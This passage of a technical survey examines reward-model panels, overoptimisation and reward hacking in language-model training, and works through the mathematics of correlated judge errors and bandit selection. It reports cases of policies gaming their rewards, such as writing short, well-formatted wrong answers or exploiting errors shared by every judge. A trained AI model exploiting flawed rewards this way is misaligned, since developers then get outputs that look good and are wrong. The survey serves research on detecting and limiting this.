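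Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each study defined true quality. Coste and colleagues used the gold model for both the training labels and the final measurements. If the gold model overrated lists, lists counted as good answers, and a small reward model that learned the same preference made no measurable error. The experiment could detect only errors that came from small models, limited data and randomly reversed labels. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and inspected the outputs, so they could find faults that no reward model penalised.

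Their main evaluator had a similar blind spot because it was trained on the same human preferences as the panels. They therefore also used a general language model, which had not been trained on those preferences, to compare the outputs. This comparison showed more overoptimisation, with win rates falling as some policies moved further from their starting point.

The amount of training differed too. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps and measured quality during training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty, for 20,000 steps in the two tasks with preference data. They argue that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest-scoring outputs available at its distance from the starting policy, so testing it then can make a panel look safer than it is.

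For a developer who trains on human preferences, the results of Eisenstein and colleagues are a better guide than those of Coste and colleagues. The Coste results are good evidence for the narrower claim that a panel can remove errors that its members don't share.

### Merged reward models

A developer can also combine the reward models' parameters, rather than their scores, into a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member. An earlier method, WARM, averages the parameters of separately trained reward models. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead copies some of a model's layers eight times and trains the copies together on preferences. One copy is always active, and the model selects among the other seven for each word or word fragment. The method then takes a weighted average of the eight copies to produce one ordinary reward model.

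In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged reward model processed a batch in 382 milliseconds, compared with 1,544 for a panel of four. A language model compared the resulting policies' answers. The best merged version won 22% of comparisons against the mean rule, lost 18% and tied the rest. Its lead was larger against the worst-case rule (28% to 12%) and the uncertainty-weighted rule (24% to 14%). A version that used fewer copies at a time during training lost to the mean rule, 12% to 17%.

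Merging did not stop overoptimisation, as the merged models' gold scores still declined after their peak, though they stayed well above those of a single ordinary reward model. In one configuration, the unmerged version's gold score generally kept rising, while the merged version's reached a higher peak and then fell. Merging also discards the separate scores, so a developer who later checked some outputs would have to go back to the unmerged model to shift weight from one copy to another.

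### When the combination itself causes the problem

A panel can fail even when every score in it is correct. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. The policy learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%.

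A correct answer in the right format would still have earned 3 points instead of 2. But the training algorithm draws eight answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once nearly all eight are short and wrong, there is rarely a correct one to reinforce. On three mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after. Two other training algorithms with the same equal weights ended at 52.5% and 54.3%, so the harm depended on the algorithm as well as the weights.

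Yuan and colleagues propose changing the weights during training, giving more weight to a reward if its average is below the others', its values vary a lot, or it has stopped improving. This raised accuracy to 60.7%, but format compliance was 70%, compared with 94% under equal weights. Fixed weights that gave correctness half of the total reached 45.9% accuracy. The method resembles the harshness rule in the previous section and shares its weakness, since a reward that stays low because its judge is wrong also gains weight. Yuan and colleagues note that the method does not check whether the rewards are valid.

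Giving a reward more weight does not guarantee more of what it measures. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy trained with 60% of the weight on correct syntax scored 0.66 for syntax, compared with 0.93 under another reward design. The policy that scored 0.66 had settled into a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the rules. A second policy responded to the weights partly as intended. These results make it risky to assume that a policy will respond smoothly when a developer adjusts the weights.

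### Limiting the search

Since quality often rises before it falls, a developer can also keep an imperfect reward model and stop optimising near the peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this "hedging". Their algorithm, HedgeTune, sets one number, such as n in best-of-n sampling. It does not weight several judges and is unrelated to the Hedge algorithm.

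The calculation replaces each score with its percentile u among the policy's ordinary outputs, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent draws then has probability density n uⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true quality of outputs at percentile u, the expected quality of the chosen output is

∫ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

HedgeTune estimates r from a sample of outputs with known true quality, and looks for the n at which this integral stops rising. Suppose true quality equals u, except in the top 5%, where the reward model is wrong and quality is 0. Expected quality is 0.45 at n = 1, rises to a maximum of 0.62 at n = 4, and falls to 0.07 by n = 50.

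Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve has at most one turning point, which is true if r rises and then falls, but not for every r. For example, if quality were 1 in the top 0.1% and between the 40th and 90th percentiles, and 0 elsewhere, expected quality would be 0.65 at n = 2, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.99 at n = 5,000. A developer should therefore look at the whole curve before trusting the value the algorithm returns.

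The same method can tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n outputs with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Khalaf and colleagues tested this on answers and gold scores released by Coste and colleagues. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection reached peak quality without the later collapse. When a reward model's scores conflicted with the gold scores throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

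HedgeTune needs true quality scores only once, before the search begins, but its calibration is based on the policy and prompts in that sample. If further training changes the policy's outputs, r may change too, and the developer would need new true quality scores to find out.

### Why no regret bound applies

Fixed equal weights are equivalent to Hedge with a learning rate η of zero, which makes the (ln N)/η term in the regret bound infinite. The actual regret can also be very large. In the earlier example of a policy that exploits three of four judges from the start, equal weights would lose 7,625 over 10,000 outputs, while the best judge would lose 500. The regret of equal weights is therefore 7,125, compared with about 42 for Hedge, and it grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

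The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules treat the judges differently from one output to the next, as the method of Yuan and colleagues does over the course of training. But they depend on the judges' scores, not on their errors. For example, a judge that gives every answer the lowest possible score always determines the worst-case aggregate, no matter how often it is wrong.

A weighting rule needs checked outcomes during training to respond to errors, and these systems do not use them for that purpose. The researchers plotted the gold model's scores but did not use them to set the weights. In the mathematics experiment, a program checked every final answer, but the result was only one of the three rewards in the sum. HedgeTune uses known true quality to decide how far to search, but it has only one judge, so it has no weights to update.

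Coste and colleagues had gold scores for 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, far more than the roughly 6,900 checked outputs Hedge needs to guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 per output with four judges. If they had used those scores to update the weights, the theorem would have applied, but only relative to the best of their reward models. If every model in a panel overrates lists, the policy could fill its answers with lists even at zero regret.

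## Errors that all the judges share

Hedge moves weight according to the differences between the judges' losses. Suppose each of 10,000 outputs completely fools all four judges, so every judge has a loss of 1 every time. The losses never differ, so the weights stay equal. The aggregate's total loss is 10,000, the same as the best judge's, so the regret is zero.

Smaller shared errors behave the same way. If all four losses on an output rise by c, the update multiplies every weight by an extra exp(−ηc), so each judge's share of the total weight stays the same. The aggregate's loss and the best judge's loss both rise by c. A developer who checks outcomes would see from the total losses that something is wrong, but could not fix it by reweighting the same four judges.

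Shared errors are more dangerous when they are rare in ordinary text. Early tests would catch a panel that failed on everything, but they can miss rare errors, which training and search may then exploit because both favour whatever scores highly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how far a search can exploit these errors.

### What averaging leaves behind

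Afrin and Shihab put all the judges on a common scale and treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. An error that raises the score of every answer to a prompt equally can't change which answer wins, so only errors that differ between answers matter. Let each judge's error have mean zero and variance σ² over the answers the policy might write, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors.

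The variance of the sum of J errors is made up of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the averaged error:

v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the errors were independent, v would be σ²/J. The panel's averaged error therefore varies as much as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which is the panel's *effective number* of judges. With ρ = 0.5, four judges count as 1.6 and ten count as 1.8. No panel with that correlation can count as more than 1/ρ, or 2.

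We can split each judge's error into a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that judge, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over J judges divides the second variance by J and leaves the first unchanged. With four judges, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the averaged error has a variance of 0.625, of which 0.5 comes from the shared part.

### How much a search can gain

Best-of-n sampling with K answers picks the answer with the highest average score from the panel. If z₁ to z_K are the panel's average errors on the K answers, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most M, the largest of these errors.

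The bound on M needs an assumption about extreme errors, which is that they are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the average of exp(sz) is at most exp(s²v/2) for every s. Then, for any positive s,

exp(s × average of M) ≤ average of exp(sM) ≤ Σₖ average of exp(szₖ) ≤ K exp(s²v/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because exp(sM) is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

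average of M ≤ (ln K)/s + sv/2.

As in the Hedge bound, one term falls and the other rises, and the sum is smallest where they are equal. This happens at s = √(2 ln K / v), and the result is

average overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K).

The judges' errors on the K answers need not be independent of each other. The same argument also bounds the quality lost in the search. The chosen answer can be worse than the best of the K only if the judges overrated it by more than they overrated the best one. The shortfall is at most the difference between those two errors, so on average it is at most 2√(2v ln K).

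The table applies this to K = 32 and σ = 1. Its last two columns give the actual averages when quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, and quality has variance 1.

| Panel | v | Bound on overstatement | Actual overstatement | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| Four judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Very many judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
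| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

Correlation also reduces how much searching a panel can withstand. A single judge has a bound of 2.6 at K = 32. Because the bound depends on v ln K, a panel with an effective number of 1.6 judges reaches 2.6 when K rises to 32^1.6, or 256. Four independent judges would reach it at 32⁴, or about a million.

The normal model behind the table cannot produce the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Faults concentrated among the highest-scoring answers can produce it, but the assumption about extreme errors may not hold for those faults.

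The bound also covers a search that generates answers one at a time and adapts to earlier scores, provided that each error, given everything before it, still has mean zero and the same limit on extremes. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can break this condition, because each update may move the policy towards text on which the judges are less accurate. Their result does not cover a policy that evolves together with its judges.

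### Why agreement is no safeguard

A developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether all the judges share an error. Suppose four judges all give lists 0.9 and plain paragraphs 0.6. They could give these scores because lists really are better by 0.3, or because the two are equally good and all four judges overrate lists.

Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem is general. For any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero, we can replace the true quality q of each answer with q + h, and every judge's error e with e − h. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so the scores and any statistics computed from them stay the same, but the averaged error falls by h. The scores therefore fit every possible shared error equally well, and we can only distinguish between these errors with further assumptions or outside evidence, such as checked outcomes.

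Judges can disagree less even as their average score becomes less accurate. Suppose we measure disagreement by the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If the judges have no systematic offsets from one another, the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For four judges with σ = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 cuts disagreement tenfold, from 0.75 to 0.075. It also raises the variance of the averaged error almost fourfold, from 0.25 to 0.925, because averaging cancels less of the error.

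Using a stronger model as a stand-in for true quality is only a partial solution. If the stand-in's errors are independent of the judges', subtracting its score from theirs makes its errors look like an error they all share. In a simulation where the judges' averaged error had a true variance of 0.625, a stand-in with error variance 1 raised the estimate to 1.63. Using two stand-ins with independent errors brought the estimate back to 0.62. But if a stand-in has the same fault as the judges, the subtraction removes that fault from the measurement, and the panel looks better than it is.

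### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested panels drawn from five reward models, three of them from the same model family. They first measured quality with a held-out reward model. A panel of four had an effective number of about 1.5 judges. With 32 answers per prompt, going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one policy and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The shortfall in quality shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first policy and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

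Their second audit used school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They tried all 31 possible panels. On average, five judges selected a correct answer on 2.8 percentage points more prompts than one judge did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

They also compared six ways of combining the full panel's scores on 120 test prompts. The policy gave 32 answers to each prompt, and at least one was correct for 44 of the prompts. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 12 prompts. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement, and choosing weights to minimise the estimated error variance each did so for 13. CARE, a method designed to model the judges' common errors, did so for 11, and the best single judge for 9. None of the differences from the mean was statistically significant. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so the test could have missed moderate differences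 between rules, but all six failed to select a correct answer for most of the 44 prompts that had one.

Afrin and Shihab also derive a certificate, which uses checked pairs of answers to guarantee a limit on the averaged error under search. With 80 pairs, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. In all 855 cases they calculated, the certificate's limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. A useful certificate would have needed about 100,000 pairs. Hedge's regret guarantee needs far fewer checked outputs, but it places no limit on shared errors.

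### How often language models make the same mistakes

The audited reward models were fairly small, but most of the evidence suggests that the errors of larger and more varied models are not more independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as correct.

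Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of agreement that corrects for the models' accuracy. Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as capability rose. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect remained after they controlled for the graded models' accuracy.

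*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72% of the time, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

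Kohli also weighted each judge by its accuracy on questions with known answers, a method similar to Hedge, which raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four datasets, neither this method nor a standard statistical alternative closed more than 11% of the gap to independent judges. Some of the apparent errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. But on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number was still 2.7.

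Adding more judges does not help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges had an effective number of only 2.0 to 2.2 on similar tasks. Adding a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a separate kind of grading system.

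The most recent measurements come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked several panels to pick the better answer in 400 pairs with known labels.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
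| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models came from different companies and had the most correlated errors. They also formed the most accurate panel, so a developer shouldn't choose judges by effective number alone. It measures only how much averaging reduces the judges' errors, regardless of their original size. A policy trained against these three judges would meet few errors at first, but the panel would offer little protection against the errors the policy did find.

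### When every judge is wrong at once

Average correlation can also miss the failures that matter most. In a controlled test by Hossain and colleagues, a subgroup of judges failed together, and the majority's decisions became less reliable. Yet the correlation between votes across the whole panel fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the apparent effective number of judges from 3.4 to 6.0.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong together. For example, suppose judges A and B are each wrong half the time, independently of each other. If judge C is wrong exactly when one of the other two is wrong and the other is right, the three are never all wrong together. If C is instead wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together a quarter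 of the time. In both cases, every judge is wrong half the time and every pairwise correlation is zero.

Chen then measured how often 67 models all failed the same problem, using 330 mathematics problems. This happened on 17 of them, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. An error in the answer key would look like a shared failure, and with only 17 such problems, a few errors would noticeably change the rate. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of questions.

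Any method that returns one of its members' answers, including a vote, fails when all the members are wrong. The same limit applies to Hedge when the judges give yes-or-no verdicts. If all the judges are wrong on the same 5% of 10,000 outputs, the aggregate makes at least 500 errors, whatever its weights. The number can be higher during training, because the policy can make shared failures more frequent than they are on ordinary questions.

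### How training amplifies a shared error

Researchers at Apple have worked out how strongly training with a KL penalty favours overrated answers. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a known formula for the policy that best balances score against the penalty. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(answer) × exp(score/λ),

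where π₀ is the starting policy and λ the strength of the penalty. If the score is too high by an amount ε, the answer's weight is exp(ε/λ) times what it would be with a correct score. This factor appears in their exact expression for the quality lost by training on an imperfect reward.

Suppose the starting policy gives a certain answer once in 10,000 times, and all four judges overrate it by 1. All other answers are equally good, and the judges score them correctly. The trained policy then gives the overrated answer 0.03% of the time with λ = 1, 1.5% with λ = 0.2, and 69% with λ = 0.1. If only one of the four judges overrated the answer, the averaged error would be 0.25, and the policy would give that answer 0.12% of the time even with λ = 0.1. Averaging therefore gives strong protection against one faulty judge but none against a fault that all four share.

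The overrated answer's weight grows exponentially, but the harm levels off once the policy gives that answer almost every time. The formula also describes a perfectly optimised policy. In tests on summarising and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence, while PPO and two other training algorithms fell well short. Ordinary training may therefore amplify an error by a different amount.

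Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from the same training process and trains a policy on their average score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, as n grows, the policy's expected true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward model the process would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves it.

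The guarantee is weak at low penalties, because the constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as exp(2R/λ)/λ when scores lie between −R and R. For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, that limit is nearly five billion. Actual panels may converge much faster than this worst case.

The panel converges on the policy trained on true quality only if the reward models' errors average to zero. If the training process gives the models a common bias, the panel converges on the policy for the biased reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the shared faults that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. In the example with λ = 0.1, a hundred reward models that all overrate the answer by 1 would still produce a policy that gives that answer 69% of the time.

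## A bandit that chooses the reward model: LASeR

Hedge needs checked outcomes, which developers rarely have for every output during training. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) describes an online learning system that doesn't need checked outcomes. The system picks one of several reward models to label each batch of training data, then measures the policy's training loss after training on that batch. Over time it learns to pick the reward models that lead to lower loss.

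### One batch, step by step

In the main experiments, the policy is Llama-3-8B and the four reward models are chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each reward model scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that answer. Each batch has 16 prompts and goes through five steps.

1. LASeR averages the policy's embeddings of the prompts (lists of 4,096 numbers that represent their content) into a single vector c.
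2. A bandit algorithm called LinUCB uses c to choose one reward model.
3. The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt, and the chosen model scores them. LASeR forms 10 pairs of answers per prompt and labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.
4. The policy trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation.
5. The bandit receives the negative of the training loss as its payoff and updates its estimates for the chosen model.

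LinUCB assumes that reward model k's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the numbers in c. It estimates the weights θₖ from the batches on which it used model k, then picks the model with the highest value of

c·θₖ + α √(cᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ c).

The first term is the predicted payoff and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₖ starts as the identity and grows by ccᵀ each time LinUCB uses model k, so the bonus shrinks for prompts similar to those the model has already handled. Without a bonus, a model that did badly on its first batch might never be chosen again.

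The training loss for one pair is −ln σ(β × margin), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and β is a positive constant. The margin is the rise in the preferred answer's log-probability since the last pass through the prompts, minus the rise in the rejected answer's. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the margin is zero, and it falls as the policy moves towards the labels. On reasoning tasks, the loss has a second term, which is lower when the policy assigns higher probability to the preferred answers. LASeR rescales payoffs to between 0 and 1, using the 20th and 80th percentiles of past payoffs as the end points.

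### Results

The table gives the policy's average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks after training with the same four reward models.

| How training used the reward models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 71.83% |
| Mean of the four scores | 73.65% |
| Weighted mean, with weights updated after each batch | 74.05% |
| One model at random per batch | 74.74% |
| The model ranked highest on a public leaderboard | 74.87% |
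| Each model in turn | 74.95% |
| The best single model in hindsight | 75.13% |
| Only the pairs on which the models agree most | 75.41% |
| LASeR | 76.32% |

LASeR beats the mean of the scores by 2.67 points, the leaderboard's top-ranked model by 1.45, and the best single model in hindsight by 1.19. The best single model in hindsight is the closest equivalent of the "best expert" in a regret bound. The lead over the leaderboard's top-ranked model is unlikely to be luck, since it was about as large when Nguyen and colleagues repeated both methods with five random seeds.

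A language model compared the trained policies' answers to open-ended requests, with a correction for length. LASeR won 56% of comparisons against the leaderboard's top-ranked model, 71% against using each model in turn, 73% against averaging the models' scores and 78% against choosing a model at random. On mathematics problems, training with LASeR took about half as long as training with the average score, because only one reward model had to score each answer. Using each model in turn took three times as long as LASeR, partly because it needed 25 passes through the data to converge, while LASeR needed 10.

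The weighted mean used the multiplicative weights algorithm, which is closely related to Hedge. Its poor result is weak evidence about Hedge with checked outcomes, because Nguyen and colleagues do not state which loss they used to update the weights.

### What a regret bound would cover

Regret here is the total payoff of the best rule for choosing reward models minus the total payoff LinUCB earned. Since the payoff is the negative training loss, low regret means that the chosen models' rankings were easy for the policy to learn, though those rankings may still be wrong.

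LinUCB's guarantee does not cover LASeR even on these terms, because it requires the weights θₖ to stay fixed. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that achievable guarantees depend on whether payoffs are stable, drifting or adversarial, and LASeR's payoffs drift as the policy changes. At the start of each pass, the preference loss is close to 0.69 whichever model LinUCB picks, and it usually falls later in the pass, so a model's payoff depends partly on when it was used.

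The bound would be too weak to help even if the payoffs were stable. For K options and d-dimensional contexts, *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* gives a regret bound of order d√(KT) for a LinUCB-type algorithm that gets feedback in every round. Ten passes through the mathematics problems take about 4,220 batches. The bound is then about 532,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, while regret can't exceed 4,220. The bound would fall below 1 per batch only after about 67 million batches, or fewer if the embeddings vary mainly in a few directions.

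EXP3, which ignores the prompts and allows payoffs to change arbitrarily, has a much more useful bound here. With suitable settings, its regret against the best fixed reward model over 4,220 batches is at most about 405, or 0.10 per batch. When Nguyen and colleagues ran LASeR with EXP3, average accuracy was 76.39%, slightly higher than with LinUCB, so matching the reward model to the prompt had no measurable benefit on these benchmarks.

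EXP3's bound still concerns ease of learning, and it limits ordinary regret, not policy regret. The separate runs that each use one reward model throughout come closer to the comparison that policy regret requires, and they are scored by correct answers. LASeR's 1.19-point lead over the best of these runs is therefore better evidence for it than any of these bounds, though it applies only to the tasks and models tested.

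### A consistent but wrong reward model

Suppose the bandit can choose between two judges. Judge A picks the better answer in 80% of pairs, and its mistakes are random. Judge B always picks the shorter answer, which is better in 40% of pairs.

A policy trained on A's labels can learn which answers are better, but it can't predict which pairs A will get wrong. Its average loss on new pairs can't fall below −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.50. B's labels always follow the same rule, so the loss on them can fall towards zero. Once β × margin reaches 2 in favour of the shorter answer in every pair, the loss is 0.13. B's payoff is then higher than A's can ever be, although B mislabels three times as many pairs.

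Training on B also makes A look worse. A scores the shorter answer higher in 44% of pairs, so if the bandit tries A at this point, the average loss is about 0.44 × 0.13 + 0.56 × 2.13, or 1.25. A single batch of training would probably not reduce this loss by much, and the bandit would go back to B. The comparison is fairer at the start of the next pass, when the margins return to zero, but A's labels are still harder to learn. The bandit can have almost no regret in payoffs while 60% of the labels are wrong, compared with 20% if it had used A.

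LASeR's own reward models may all lean in B's direction. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so it usually falls as the answer gets longer. If the four models do all lean that way, choosing among them would not remove the bias.

### The case for using the training loss

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low loss shows that the reward model's rankings are informative and consistent, because they helped the policy separate good answers from bad ones. They add that the policy has already learned from human-written answers, so it can distinguish good answers from bad to some extent before preference training begins. On a benchmark of labelled pairs, Llama-3-8B usually gave the better answer a slightly higher probability. Agreement with the policy is therefore some evidence that a ranking is right, but this evidence is weakest on the pairs where the policy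 is mistaken, where correct labels would help most.

Three of their tests bear on this argument.

- They added random noise to the reward models' scores. At one noise level, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 0.55 points with LASeR and by 1.6 points when training used each model in turn. Random noise makes rankings hard to learn, so a payoff based on the loss should detect it. B's fault is the opposite kind.
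- They replaced the reward models with automatic measures of reasoning quality and added some that correlate poorly with human ratings. LASeR lost 0.13 points and taking turns lost 2.15. This comes closer to the example, since an irrelevant measure can be perfectly consistent, but none of the measures was built to be both easy to learn and usually wrong.
- They paid the bandit for correctness instead, scoring each pair by whether the preferred answer was right minus whether the rejected one was. Average accuracy fell to 73.87%, below random choice.

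The last result may reflect how little information the correctness payoff carried more than the merits of the training loss. The payoff is zero whenever both answers in a pair are right or both are wrong. LinUCB might therefore have settled on an arbitrary model, and the average accuracy with a single model was 73.62%.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that LASeR needs at least one reward model to agree reasonably well with human judgment on each prompt. They also warn that the bandit could wrongly favour a reward model built from the same language model as the policy, which is a version of the problem with B.

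### An independent test

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2026) tested LASeR with four smaller reward models while developing a rival method. LASeR did worse than both a majority vote of the four models and the best single model on all five benchmarks. They found that LinUCB often settled on one model after a few batches. They trained for only one pass, which gave LASeR less time to learn than it had in the original experiments.

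They also measured how often each method's labels matched human labels on 2,939 pairs. For each pair, at least one of the four models matched the human label.

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| Majority vote | 85.64% |
| New method, learning only from training loss | 85.68% |
| Best single reward model | 87.65% |
| As above for the new method, but comparing losses across all four models | 87.72% |
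| New method, learning only from earlier human labels | 87.92% |
| New method, learning from both | 88.23% |

The new method first uses about 50,000 other human-labelled pairs to learn which reward model to trust for each kind of pair, then updates its choices using the training loss. Most of its improvement over random choice comes from the human labels. Adding the training loss raises accuracy by only 0.31 points.

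The training loss is a better signal when the payoff depends on whether the chosen model's loss is at or below the average for all four models on the same pair. This comparison removes differences in difficulty and timing between batches. The method then matches the best single model without human labels, which helps a developer who doesn't know which model is best. But it requires running every reward model, and the test replayed fixed pairs, so the policy could not write new answers that exploited the selected reward model.

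Wu and Lu recognise that the training loss could favour reward models that simply agree with the policy, and they give two replies. The first is that such a model's loss should rise once the bandit tries other models and the policy's answers change. The second is that good reward models tend to be more consistent, which makes their labels easier to learn. The first reply depends on continued exploration, but LinUCB often stopped exploring in their own experiments. Even if the answers did change, B's rule would still work on any pair with different lengths. The second reply may well be right about good models, but B is also consistent, so its labels are easy to learn too.

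### Paying for feedback on quality

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* studies a bandit whose payoff is the actual quality of the responses. A router sends each of T user prompts to one of K experts, which are language models, and a person or a stronger model rates the responses to only m of the prompts.

The router asks for a rating about once every T/m prompts and may choose any earlier prompt for it. It picks the one that most increases the determinant of λI + Σ xxᵀ, where the sum runs over the embeddings x of the prompts already rated. This favours prompts unlike those it has already learned from. If each check reveals the quality of every expert's response, regret is of order dT/√m, apart from logarithms. If it reveals only the response that the user saw, regret is √K times as large. Checking one prompt in a hundred therefore makes the bound ten times as large as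 checking them all. (Label-efficient versions of Hedge also work with occasional checks.)

In a simulation with six experts, 60,000 prompts and 40-dimensional embeddings, 1,000 checks of all the experts' responses gave a total regret of 673, or about 0.011 per prompt. With 20,000 checks, total regret was 74. When each check covered only the chosen expert, total regret was 3,583 with 1,000 checks and 1,568 with 20,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theoretical bound for 1,000 checks of all the experts is about 75,900, which is more than the largest possible regret of 60,000.

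A developer could use the same approach to choose among reward models, although the paper doesn't consider this. Each checked pair tests all the reward models at once, because it shows which of them ranked the pair correctly. After 20 checked pairs in the example above, B would have made about 12 mistakes and A about 4, however easy B's labels were to learn.

The regret bound would then apply to the right quantity, but its assumptions might still fail. It requires a fixed linear relation between the prompt and each expert's expected quality. This is plausible when the experts are fixed language models answering users, but a reward model's accuracy on a prompt depends on the answers it compares, which change as the policy trains. The ratings must also be free of the reward models' errors, and a stronger language model used to produce them may make the same errors.

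Developers can also use feedback to correct individual labels. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, Xu et al. (2025) send the pairs that a reward model is uncertain about to a stronger language model during training. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. This method would not catch a reward model like B that was equally certain about every pair, because none of its mistakes would reach the stronger model.

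## An evaluator panel that failed, and the effect of a few true answers

True answers would show that a consistent judge like B is wrong, but the training loss that guides LASeR would not. True answers are expensive to collect, so it matters how few a developer needs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on judges' opinions alone until the method failed, then tried adding true answers for a small share of the problems.

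### Training on a judge's opinion

The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. A judge read the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the reply "Yes". A probability of 1 gives a reward of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, and 0.01 gives −4.6.

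The policy wrote six solutions to each problem, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. In the main runs, the policy also judged the solutions. Across six trials, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about as well. With two other frozen models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, as judges, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

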